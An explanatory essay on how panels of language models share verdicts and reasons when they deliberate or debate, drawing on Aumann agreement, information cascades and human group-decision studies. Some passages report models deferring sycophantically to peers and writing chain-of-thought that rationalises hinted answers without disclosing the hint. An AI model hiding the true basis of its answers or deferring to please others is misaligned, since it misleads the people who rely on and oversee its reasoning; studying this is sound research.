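# Sharing arguments without verdicts when several AI models deliberate or debate

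## What a panel of models can show its members

A panel of language models is a group of models that answer the same question and may revise their answers after seeing some of one another's work. Researchers have tried panels on mathematics, factual questions, forecasting and the evaluation of other models' output. The panel's designer decides whether members see one another's verdicts, reasons or both. A verdict is the conclusion a member has reached, which may be an option, a score, an estimate or a probability. Reasons are the evidence and inferences behind that conclusion.

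Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, put 202 yes-or-no questions about future events to panels of three models. One question was whether initial claims for US unemployment insurance would exceed 220,000 in the week ended June 21, 2025. The mixed panels consisted of OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini Pro 2.5. Each model wrote a rationale and a probability on its own, then read those of the other two and gave an updated forecast. The median of the three became the panel's answer. In some panels all members had the same background information, and in others each held a different piece of it. On the unemployment question, one piece was the latest weekly figure, 247,000 claims, and another was a report that employers had announced 93,816 job cuts in May, 47 percent more than a year earlier.

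Suppose the three models start with forecasts of 62, 80 and 85 percent (these figures are invented). If the model at 62 sees only the numbers, it can tell that its forecast is the lowest, but it can't tell whether its peers have information it missed or share a mistake. If it sees only the reasons, it gets the information about the job cuts and has to work out how far they should move a forecast. If it sees both, it also gets the figure a peer reached from the job cuts. Schneider and Schramm's panels always saw both, as most panels do.

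### The common procedure

Nearly all panels run through the same four steps:

1. Each member records a private first answer before it sees anything from the others.
2. The system passes some part of each member's response to its peers. This is the exchange.
3. Each member revises privately, without watching the others revise.
4. A fixed rule combines the revised answers into one, usually a majority vote for options or a median for probabilities.

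Some designs repeat the exchange and the revision for several rounds. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, write the revision as a function, which in slightly simplified notation is

xᵢ(t+1) = Uᵢ(q, xᵢ(t), X₋ᵢ(t)).

Here q is the question, xᵢ(t) is member i's own response in round t, and X₋ᵢ(t) is the set of the other members' responses in that round. In the standard procedure, X₋ᵢ(t) contains full responses, including both verdicts and reasons. To withhold part of each response, a designer chooses a filter f, so that member i receives f(xⱼ) instead of xⱼ from each other member j.

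### What a message can contain

Members can share more than verdicts and reasons. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of opinion convergence among agents, each agent replies in three fixed fields: a stance on a seven-step scale from strongly against to strongly for, a confidence from 0 to 100, and two or three sentences of reasoning. Because the fields are separate, a program can easily delete one and forward the rest. The confidence field needs some care, because a confidence of 90 next to reasoning that plainly argues for "yes" reveals most of the verdict even if the stance is deleted.

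Agents can also share evidence without an argument. The prompt in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) gives each agent some documents that only it has found. In every discussion round, the agent writes a private answer, a public answer for the group, and the label of one document to share. The others can then read that document and draw their own conclusions.

A panel can also show its members who wrote each response. Standard prompts label each response as the model's own or a peer's, and Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, found that these labels matter a good deal. They measured how often a model that disagreed with its peer adopted the peer's answer and how often it kept its own. For one model, Qwen-32B, the gap between the two rates on a multiple-choice knowledge test was 0.608 with the labels and 0.024 without them.

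Finally, a message can include a tally of votes ("three of four chose B"), which summarizes the verdicts without names or reasons. Readers can work out a tally from any list of verdicts, and a phrase such as "most of us agree" can add one to a message meant to carry only reasons.

Setting names, confidence and tallies aside, the two main choices produce four possible exchanges.

| | Reasons hidden | Reasons shown |
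|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts hidden** | Reconsideration control: the member answers again with nothing from its peers | Arguments-only exchange |
| **Verdicts shown** | Verdict-only exchange | Full exchange, the usual form |

The reconsideration control is needed because models change their answers when someone merely asks them to think again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. On the questions where the copies disagreed, 37 percent of the answers changed on a second try with no peer material in view. Without this control, an experimenter would have attributed those changes to the peers. The study also tested a verdict-only exchange and a full exchange, but not an arguments-only one.

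An arguments-only exchange removes each model's final estimate but keeps figures that serve as evidence, so the description people sometimes use, sharing reasons "without numbers", is imprecise. On the unemployment question, a model could still share "claims reached 247,000 in the latest week" or a base rate, such as the share of past weeks in which claims stayed above a threshold. It would leave out "So I put this at 85 percent", and it should also leave out "So this is very likely", because that is a verdict in words.

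Arguments are harder to separate from verdicts when the verdict can be calculated from the reasons. An early demonstration of multi-agent debate used a school problem about a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, then added 175 + 140 + 280 to get 595. Deleting "595" from that solution would not hide the answer, because the other members could do the addition themselves. Withholding verdicts matters more for forecasts, estimates and judgments, where two members can accept the same facts and still reach different conclusions.

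### Two procedures called debate

The word "debate" covers two procedures with different purposes. In multi-agent debate, the panel members answer the question themselves and revise their answers after reading each other's responses. In debate before a judge, models argue for opposing answers and the judge decides between them.

Judged debate came first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to check directly. Two agents state answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing the other's errors. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the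 second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge needs to follow only this one line of argument. Irving and his co-authors hoped that lying in such a game would be harder than refuting a lie.

The common form of multi-agent debate goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which is also the source of the treasure-chest problem. Du, Li and colleagues had several copies of a ChatGPT model answer independently, then pasted the other copies' full responses into each copy's prompt and asked for an updated response. There was no judge, and the copies weren't competing. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems was 81.8 percent, compared with 67.0 percent for a single copy and 69.0 percent for a majority vote with no exchange.

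A panel member's verdict shows what the member concluded when it worked alone. In a judged debate where the organiser assigns the sides, a debater's answer is a position to defend, so the judge learns very little from it about what the model would have said if asked directly.

### Why a member changes its answer

A member whose estimate moves from 62 to 78 percent after an exchange may have learned something, or it may have moved for worse reasons, several of which researchers have named.

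Anchoring is the influence of a previously seen number on a later estimate. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65, even though the subjects had no reason to think the wheel's number was informative. A panel member might likewise drift toward a peer's estimate of 80 simply because it has read the number. Hiding verdicts removes the most obvious anchor, but a figure left in as evidence could in principle have the same effect.

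Conformity means moving to a peer's or a majority's verdict because others hold it, whatever their reasons. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two influences that can cause this. Informational influence leads a person to accept what another says "as evidence about reality", while normative influence leads a person to meet the expectations of others. If the forecaster at 62 percent moves because two competent colleagues have probably noticed something, the influence is informational, and only that kind gives any reason to expect a better forecast. If the forecaster moves to avoid being the odd one out, the influence is normative.

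Deutsch and Gerard had students judge the lengths of lines after hearing or seeing wrong answers from others. Students who kept no record of their own judgment made about seven errors in the others' direction when face to face, and about six when anonymous. Those who first wrote their judgment on paper made fewer than three. This gives some support for having members answer privately first, at least among people. A model has no memory of its first answer unless the system puts it back in the prompt, so any commitment to that answer has to come from the system's design.

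Normative conformity, or following peers in order to fit in, can be tested in language models without settling what the models want. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, asked models to vote on whether a banana or an apple should decorate a room. They gave each model a private preference for one fruit, showed it peers who favoured the other, and varied only the social setting, for instance whether the ballot carried the voter's name. The peers' opinions were equally informative either way, so any extra following under a named ballot counts as normative. Up to five of the six models showed some normative conformity across the settings tested.

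Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is addressing, at the cost of accuracy. Researchers first studied it in conversations with users, and Choi, Zhu and Li extend the term to a model that defers to a peer even when its own belief was stronger. They call the opposite fault self-bias, where a model keeps its earlier answer despite good evidence against it. Du and colleagues had already noted that their models were "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback. Prompts that made the models more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

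### Combining and scoring the answers

A majority vote takes the option most members chose: if five members answer A, A, B, A and C, the panel answers A. (Strictly, many systems accept the most common answer even when it falls short of half.)

Probabilities need a measure that gives credit for being nearly right. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed what is now called the Brier score for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.80 for an event that happens scores (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04, and lower is better. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so the same forecast scores −ln(0.80), or about 0.22.

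The Brier score and log loss differ in how they penalize confident mistakes. A forecast of 0.99 for an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log loss of 4.61. Log loss has no maximum, so a few overconfident answers can dominate a panel's average. Under both measures, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its honest probability. For scale, in Schneider and Schramm's experiment, the log loss of mixed panels that shared the same information fell from 0.501 before the exchange to 0.481 after it.

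### The dispute over withholding verdicts

The case for withholding verdicts starts with the value of independent opinions. If three members are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 78.4 percent of the time. If they always give the same answer, the vote is right 70 percent of the time, no better than a single member. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) estimates that three debating agents end up with roughly one independent opinion among them, while agents that reason without communicating keep substantially more. It also traces much of the influence to the moment just after an agent reads its peers' responses, before it has written any reasoning of its own. This is what one would expect if much of the influence came from seeing peers' answers, though the agents could also see their peers' arguments.

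Losing independence harms a panel only if the panel gains nothing in return. It does no harm, for instance, when three members all converge on the right answer. A verdict also sums up how a peer weighed everything it considered, including what it did not write down, and reasons alone can leave that unclear. A forecaster may list three worries about a prediction and still give it a 90 percent chance of being right. A reader who sees only the worries will probably doubt the prediction too much.

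The more serious objection is that reasons can mislead too. Hao and colleagues picked out cases where GPT-4o looked susceptible and showed it a peer's wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64.4 percent of the time when it came alone and 87.0 percent when it came with a plausible argument. Two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, adopted wrong answers less often, but they also did so more often when an argument was included. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) let groups of small models exchange answers and reasoning on common-sense questions. The majority vote was less accurate after the exchange in all ten groupings, though in some cases by less than a point.

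Neither result shows what happens when the verdict is hidden, because both experiments presented the wrong answer together with the argument for it. Hiding the answer might help by leaving members no conclusion to copy, but it might also hurt by hiding the fact that their peers disagree, which is an obvious warning that one of the arguments is bad.

Bao and colleagues instead attribute the problem to members not having to respond to any particular claim by a peer, which in their view makes the standard exchange closer to answer sharing than to deliberation. They left every verdict visible but had each member write a comment to each of the others before anyone revised. Majority accuracy rose by an average of 3.52 percentage points over standard debate on three benchmarks. The method requires extra messages, with a panel of four needing twelve such comments in every round.

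## What a number tells a peer and what only a reason can tell

A probability given without reasons can carry more information than it appears to. Economists have proved that two ideal reasoners who exchange only probabilities must end up agreeing, and often they reach the same estimate they would have reached by sharing everything they know. Reasons would add little on a panel that met the conditions for this result, but panels of language models don't meet them, and what reasons can add depends on which conditions fail.

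### How ideal reasoners come to agree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, imagined two people with a common prior, meaning they would assign the same probabilities if neither had seen any evidence. Each then learns something different and updates by Bayes' rule. Aumann proved that if their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong requirement because each person must know both probabilities, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows this, and so on without end.

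To prove this, let P be the set of possibilities that remain open given what the two people know in common. P divides into separate cases according to what the first person might have learned. The first person's probability is q₁ in every one of these cases, since otherwise q₁ would not be common knowledge. The event's probability given P is an average over the cases, so it is also q₁. The same reasoning for the second person gives q₂. The event has only one probability given P, so q₁ = q₂.

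The theorem leaves open how two people would get to that point. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) gives a procedure. One person states a probability. The other works out which observations could have led to it, rules out the rest, and replies with an updated probability. They continue until neither changes. If each could have learned only finitely many things, the exchange always ends in agreement.

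An example adapted from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates this. Someone rolls a fair die and gets a 1. Bob learns only whether the roll is 1 to 3 or 4 to 6, so he knows it is 1 to 3. Carly learns only whether it is 1 to 4 or 5 to 6, so she knows it is 1 to 4. Both want to know the probability that the roll is a 3 or a 4.

1. Bob reports 1/3. He would have reported the same figure for a roll of 4 to 6, so Carly learns nothing.
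2. Carly reports 1/2. She would have reported 0 for a 5 or 6, so her figure confirms a roll of 1 to 4. Bob already knew that, and stays at 1/3.
3. Bob reports 1/3 again. If the roll had been a 4, he would by now be certain of it and would have reported 1. Carly rules out the 4.
4. Carly reports 1/3, and they agree.

Carly could learn something from an unchanged number only because she knew what Bob might have seen and how he would have responded in each case, and trusted him to reason without mistakes. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number n, there is a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and then agree on the nth.

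### Agreement that leaves information unused

Suppose two people each see a different one of two fair coins, and the question is whether the coins match. Whatever each person sees, the other coin has an even chance of matching it, so both report 50 percent. Their probabilities are equal and common knowledge, as the theorem requires, but they could repeat them forever without learning anything. If one of them said "mine is heads", the other would know whether the coins match.

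Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, use almost the same example and call the outcome a false consensus. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, trace it to the way the two pieces of information combine. Learning one coin does nothing to improve the forecast of someone who knows neither, but it cuts the expected squared error from 1/4 to zero for someone who already knows the other. The coins are informational complements, worth more together than apart. Pieces of information are substitutes when each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Frongillo and his co-authors proved that when the substitutes condition holds throughout an exchange, people who are close to agreement are also close to the estimate they would reach by pooling all their information.

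Kong and Schoenebeck proved a similar result for conditionally independent information. Two people's information is conditionally independent if, once the true answer is known, what one saw gives no clue to what the other saw. Two doctors who run separate tests for the same disease, with unrelated errors, come close to this. In such cases, ideal reasoners need to share only their probabilities, not their reasons.

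False consensus may be rare, however. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, with a randomly chosen prior, exchanging probabilities leads to the fully informed answer in a single step with probability 1. In the coin example, if each coin has a 51 percent chance of landing heads, a person who sees heads reports a 51 percent chance of a match and a person who sees tails reports 49 percent. The report reveals how the coin landed, so the other person can work out whether the coins match. But this works only if the number is exact and the listener knows how to decode it. A panel member that rounded to the nearest five points would report 50 percent either way, and the information would be lost.

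Stopping an exchange at the first sign of consensus may end it too early. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives an example in which two perfectly rational people agree on 1/4 for four announcements in a row, then jump to 3/4 with no new evidence from outside. The repeated announcements had let them rule out possibilities. The paper also proves that almost any finite sequence of probabilities could come from a rational exchange, provided that nobody disagrees with a person who has just claimed certainty. Someone who sees only the numbers therefore can't tell whether the participants are updating well.

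### Counting shared evidence once

A more ordinary difficulty arises when panel members have some of the same evidence, and it's easiest to see in odds. Odds of 8:1 mean eight chances that the event happens for every one that it doesn't, a probability of 8/9, or about 89 percent. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, how many times more probable the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it weren't. When pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, one multiplies the prior odds by each ratio to get the updated odds.

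Suppose the prior odds are even and three models have read the same report, which has a likelihood ratio of 4. Each model also has a private clue.

| | Shared report | Private clue | Odds the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 2 | 8:1 |
| Model B | 4 | 2 | 8:1 |
| Model C | 4 | 1/2 | 2:1 |

Counting everything once gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 1/2 = 8, so the correct pooled odds are 8:1, or 89 percent. A member that treated the three reported odds as independent would multiply them and get 128:1, or 99 percent, because it would count the report three times. If the event did not happen, the log loss would be 4.86 at 128:1 and 2.20 at 8:1. Averaging the three probabilities gives about 81 percent, which is too low.

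The median is right here only by luck. If model C's clue had also been worth 2, all three models would have reported 8:1, making the median 8:1, while the correct pooled odds would have been 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32:1.

No formula can solve this from the numbers alone. If the models had read three independent sets of evidence worth 8, 8 and 2, they would have reported the same odds as before, but 128:1 would have been correct. To tell the two situations apart, a member needs to know where its peers' confidence comes from. If all three mention the same report, each can count it once and then add the private clues. The reasons have to identify the source, because one like "Recent data point upward" would leave a reader unsure whether the models had seen one set of data or three.

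Without the shared report, the three models would have only their private clues and report 2:1, 2:1 and 1:2. Multiplying these gives 2:1, or 67 percent, which is correct, and an explanation would add nothing. Numbers would also be enough if every model knew beforehand that all the others had read the report and that it multiplied the odds by 4, since each could divide the reported odds by 4 to recover the private clue. Explanations are needed when the models don't know how much their evidence overlaps.

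A probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Aumann considered a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Someone who has seen one toss, a head, should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so should someone who has seen three heads and a tail. Suppose a listener has seen one head and three tails, and hears a peer report 2/3. The pooled estimate is 3/7, about 43 percent, if the peer saw one toss, but 50 percent if the peer saw four. Ideal reasoners could work out which is right by exchanging further probabilities, but the peer could settle it at once by saying "I saw three heads in four tosses."

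### What explanations add, and how to pay for them

Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, turned this point about overlap into a general model. They divide all the evidence into pieces and label each piece with the exact set of experts who hold it. In the example above, all three models hold the report, and each clue belongs to only one of them. An expert's belief reflects the sum of the pieces that expert holds. A rationale, in their sense, breaks that sum into its parts, so a later expert can see which pieces are new and discard the ones already counted. A single rationale doesn't help with this, because finding an overlap requires something to compare the rationale with.

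To measure the benefit, they assume that experts arrive one at a time and that their evidence follows normal distributions. Let τ be the average distance that one expert's evidence moves the logarithm of the odds toward the truth, and let ρ be the share of evidence that any two experts have in common. If t experts reveal only their beliefs, the combined evidence moves the log odds by an average of

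tτ / (1 + (t − 1)ρ).

With rationales, the first expert adds τ and each later expert t adds only what is new, which the model sets at

τ(1 − ρ)^(1 + (t − 2)α).

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly later experts run out of new things to contribute. When any two experts share half their evidence (ρ = 0.5), the formulas give these totals, in multiples of τ:

| Experts | Beliefs only | Rationales, new evidence runs out fast (α = 1) | Rationales, new evidence runs out slowly (α = 0.5) |
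|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.71 |

In the fast case, rationales bring the group to the same limit sooner. In the slow case, they also raise the limit, because experts who exchange only beliefs can't separate new evidence from old. If one expert's evidence typically moves even odds to 4:1, the two limits in the last row correspond to 16:1 and about 43:1. Rationales bring no gain when the experts have no evidence in common (ρ = 0) or all of it in common (ρ = 1).

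If anything, the comparison overstates how well experts do when they share only beliefs. It assumes that experts without rationales still know ρ and discount their peers' figures accordingly, which a real panel would struggle to do. But the model also assumes that a rationale is complete, so that anyone who reads it can work out its author's belief exactly. Under that assumption, withholding the verdict would make no difference, because readers could infer it. The model therefore supports sharing reasons, but it can't settle whether to share verdicts as well.

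The second half of *Tell Me Why* deals with the problem that explanations take effort and a forecaster paid for accuracy has no reason to write one. In the proposed mechanism, each expert reports to a supervisor, who reports an updated probability to the person who wants the forecast. The expert's payment depends on how much the supervisor's logarithmic score improves. Moving the supervisor from 50 to 80 percent earns ln(0.80/0.50) = 0.47 units if the event happens and loses 0.92 if it doesn't. A truthful expert would move the supervisor just as far with a bare probability, so this payment alone would not produce explanations. The supervisor therefore commits in advance to ignoring any report without a rationale, and the payments are large enough to make writing one worthwhile.

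Srinivasan and his co-authors proved that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no expert gains by being dishonest if the others are honest. But the incentive to be honest is weaker for the rationale than for the belief. An expert who relied on a widely shared report could attribute the same probability to a private tip and earn the same payment, leaving later experts to double-count the report. Adding a reward for the supervisor's future accuracy removes this freedom. A prompt can make a language model write an explanation without any payment, but it doesn't ensure that the explanation is the right one, and neither would a reward based only on moving a reader's estimate.

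### How a run of verdicts can hide evidence

Verdicts are least informative when people choose in sequence. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes 100 people choosing between restaurants A and B, with initial odds of 51 to 49 in A's favour. Each person has a private clue of equal quality, and 99 of the clues favour B. The one person whose clue favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's clue favours B, but it and the first person's clue cancel out. That leaves only the initial odds, so the second person also goes to A. The second person would have chosen A with either clue, so the third person learns nothing from that choice and goes to A too, as does everyone after.

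In an information cascade, people rationally ignore their own evidence because of the choices they have seen others make. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, analysed a version in which people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose each person has a clue that is right 70 percent of the time.

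1. Ann has a favourable clue and adopts, which reveals her clue to everyone.
2. Bob has a favourable clue and adopts. With an unfavourable one, the evidence would have been balanced and he would have tossed a coin.
3. Carol has an unfavourable clue. She knows Ann's clue was favourable and that Bob's probably was. Taking her own clue into account, she puts the chance that adoption is right at 57 percent, so she adopts.
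4. Dan can see that Carol would have adopted with either clue. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

The formula in the 1992 paper gives a long sequence of such people about a 75 percent chance of ending in the correct cascade, barely better than one person's chance of being right alone. A majority of nine independent clues would be right 90 percent of the time. If people could see one another's clues as well as their choices, the evidence would keep accumulating and later people would almost certainly choose correctly.

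Seeing probabilities would also help. Carol would report 57 percent with an unfavourable clue and 88 percent with a favourable one, so Dan could recover the clue from her number. In their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain that cascades generally don't form when people's choices respond to small changes in their private evidence. Showing a panel a list of chosen options is therefore riskier than showing it a list of probabilities, even though both are verdicts.

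Banerjee noted that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. The usual panel procedure goes further by having every member give a first answer privately. This prevents a cascade before the first exchange but not in later rounds, when members read revised answers that already depend on one another. A chain of models in which each reads its predecessors' answers has no such protection. The order also matters in a chain, because a slightly better-informed first speaker can start a cascade immediately. According to the survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted in reverse order of seniority, which limits the influence of the most senior.

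Cascades are also fragile. They are based on only a little more evidence than any single person holds, so publicly disclosing one more clue can be enough to break one. In a panel, a single member could do the same by stating its evidence.

### What a verdict contains that its reasons leave out

The arguments so far have favoured reasons, but they depend on people being able to state what they know, and often people can't. An experienced nurse may correctly predict that a patient is about to get worse but be unable to name more than one of the signs. This tacit knowledge informs the nurse's verdict but is missing from the explanation. In a passage from *Are Disagreements Honest?* that Econlib quotes, Cowen and Hanson call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

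Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds. It has a clue it can describe, which doubles the odds, and a general impression it can't describe, which triples them, so its verdict is 6:1. A reader who sees only its reasons reaches 2:1. A reader who also sees the verdict can notice that it is stronger than the stated evidence warrants. The difference might come from expertise or overconfidence, and the reader has little way to tell which without a record of the forecaster's past accuracy.

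Language models have something like tacit knowledge. They often write out a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that leads up to an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases in which a model makes an error in one of these steps, doesn't acknowledge correcting it, and still reaches the right answer. Some of the computation behind the answer must have happened outside the written steps. A peer that received only those steps would get the error and miss the right answer.

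A model can also settle on an answer before it starts writing its chain of thought, so that the written reasons justify a choice already made. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines such cases. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* summarises earlier experiments in which researchers rearranged the material in a prompt to favour one answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now old models, often chose that answer without mentioning the arrangement, and when it was wrong they wrote detailed arguments for it. Newer reasoning models disclose such influences more often, but still far from always. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews one result in which models trained to reason by reinforcement learning acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time.

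A reason written afterwards can still be useful to a peer. If a model guesses an answer and then finds a valid proof, the proof is as good as any other. The reader needs to know whether the facts are true and the argument holds, and it can check at least some of this. Selective reasons do more damage. Suppose a member has clues worth 3, 2 and 1/3, so its honest verdict is 2:1. If it mentions only the two favourable clues, a reader will arrive at 6:1. In this case showing the verdict would help, because the reader could tell from the 2:1 odds that the argument had left something out.

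Unacknowledged influences cause a different problem when verdicts are visible. Suppose two members rely on the same misleading hint, but each gives a different plausible reason for its answer. A reader who sees their verdicts may take them for independent judgments and count the hint twice. If the reader sees only the reasons, it has no verdicts to count, though the hint can still affect which reasons it receives. Unfaithful explanations therefore weaken the case for both full and arguments-only exchanges.

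### Models that learned from the same data

Language models depart from the theory in several ways. They may not share a prior, and even if they did, they would need to know what each peer could have seen and what it would have reported in each case, as Carly did with Bob. They would also have to trust one another's reasoning. Aumann, citing Tversky and Kahneman's work, pointed out that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors, and so may reasonably continue to disagree. Experiments are needed to show how models respond to a peer's probability.

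Conditional independence is the assumption that fails most clearly. If models' errors were independent, two wrong models would choose the same wrong answer only by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Errors were more alike among models from the same company or with the same basic design, and also among more accurate models, even those from different companies. Choosing the best model from each of several developers may therefore provide less independence than it seems to. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, notes that shared training data, designs and prompts tend to make models fail on the same questions.

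*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how this can reduce accuracy. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Some of that shortfall may come from including weaker models in the vote. But if the errors had been independent, 15 models with an accuracy of only 75 percent each would have reached a correct majority about 98 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, so the models had plenty of knowledge to share in an exchange.

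Reasons may help less with this kind of overlap than they do in the model of Srinivasan and his co-authors. A panel member can name a report that it found in its prompt, but it usually can't trace a belief to the pages it was trained on. Two models that absorbed the same misconception might defend it with different words and examples, which a reader could easily mistake for two separate pieces of evidence. Explanations should therefore prevent more double counting when the overlap is in documents that members can cite than when it is in their training.

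## What human groups do with each other's verdicts and reasons

People aren't ideal reasoners either, and since the 1950s researchers have run experiments in which people see one another's verdicts, reasons, or both. Seeing reasons has usually helped more than seeing verdicts alone. It is less clear whether adding verdicts to reasons helps or hurts, because few experiments have directly compared sharing both with sharing reasons alone.

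### When the evidence is spread across a group

A group's first verdicts are most misleading when every member holds a lopsided sample of the evidence. In such a task, which psychologists call a hidden profile, the best option becomes apparent only when the members combine what they know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give an example in which three people, X, Y and Z, must choose between A and B. Seven points favour A, four favour B, and all eleven are equally convincing.

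| | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| X knows | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Y knows | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Z knows | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| The group knows | all seven | all four |

Each person counts three points for A and four for B, so a vote before any discussion would be unanimous for B. Anyone who knew all eleven points would choose A.

In the experiment, university students read about three candidates for student body president and then met in groups of four to pick one. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. When everyone read the full descriptions, 83 percent of the groups chose A. Other groups had the same facts between them, but each member saw only two of A's good points and all four of the bad ones. Only 18 percent of those groups chose A, even though the instructions had warned members that others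 in the group might know things they didn't.

Discussion did not correct the first impressions. In the groups whose descriptions favoured B, 61 percent of the students preferred B beforehand and 75 percent did afterwards. Across the experiment, when at least three of a group's four members started with the same favourite, that candidate won in 30 of 31 groups.

Stasser and Titus give two reasons for this. People tend to bring up points that support the candidate they already prefer, and a fact that several people know has more chances to come up. If each of four members has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any given fact he or she knows, a fact known to all four will come up 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and a fact known to only one will come up 30 percent of the time. A memory test fitted this account. Where members had held different facts, a good exchange would have taught them the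 winning candidate's bad points, but they remembered the candidate's good points better after the discussion.

The quality of a group's decision depends on how much its members discuss facts that only some of them hold. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts they all had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected decision quality. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was split among members than when every member had all of it.

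A panel of language models avoids part of this problem because a program can forward everything each model writes. But if the models were selective about which reasons they wrote down, the others would still lack some of the facts.

### Hearing the verdicts first

Stasser and Titus let their groups announce preferences whenever they liked, so their results can't separate the effect of hearing verdicts from the effect of leaving facts out. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, separated the two in four experiments. In the first three, participants read partial information about candidates for a job. The experimenters then showed some participants made-up preferences and said they came from the other members of their group. The rest learned nothing about preferences. Everyone then received the information that the other members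 had. In one version, described in strategy+business' *Listen First, Comment Later*, there were four candidates for a job as an airline pilot.

Both sets of participants therefore had all the facts they needed, but those who hadn't heard the others' preferences were more likely to find the best candidate. Those who had heard them paid less attention to the information that followed, and this statistically accounted for their worse choices. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt ruled out the explanations that people were defending their own position or that the preferences simply gave them more to take in. Hearing preferences led to worse choices even when one of the other members favoured the best candidate. Jarrett (2010) reports in *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* that in the fourth experiment, 180 students held real discussions in 60 groups of three, and the groups that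 began by sharing preferences again did worse.

This is the closest human counterpart to comparing a full exchange with an arguments-only exchange, and the result favours withholding verdicts. In the first three experiments, however, participants read mainly information about the candidates, and none of it was a fluent, mistaken argument for the wrong one. The experiments therefore can't show whether hiding a verdict protects people from bad reasoning.

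The other limitation is that hidden profiles are designed to make most first verdicts wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that people who read all the evidence carefully find the right answer 60 percent of the time, and that seeing verdicts leads 30 percent of people to stop reading and follow the majority. In a hidden profile where the majority is always wrong, accuracy falls from 60 to 42 percent. On ordinary questions where the majority is right 80 percent of the time, it rises to 66 percent. A designer applying the finding needs to know how often the panel's first majority is right, and whether its wrong majorities come from evidence that only some members hold.

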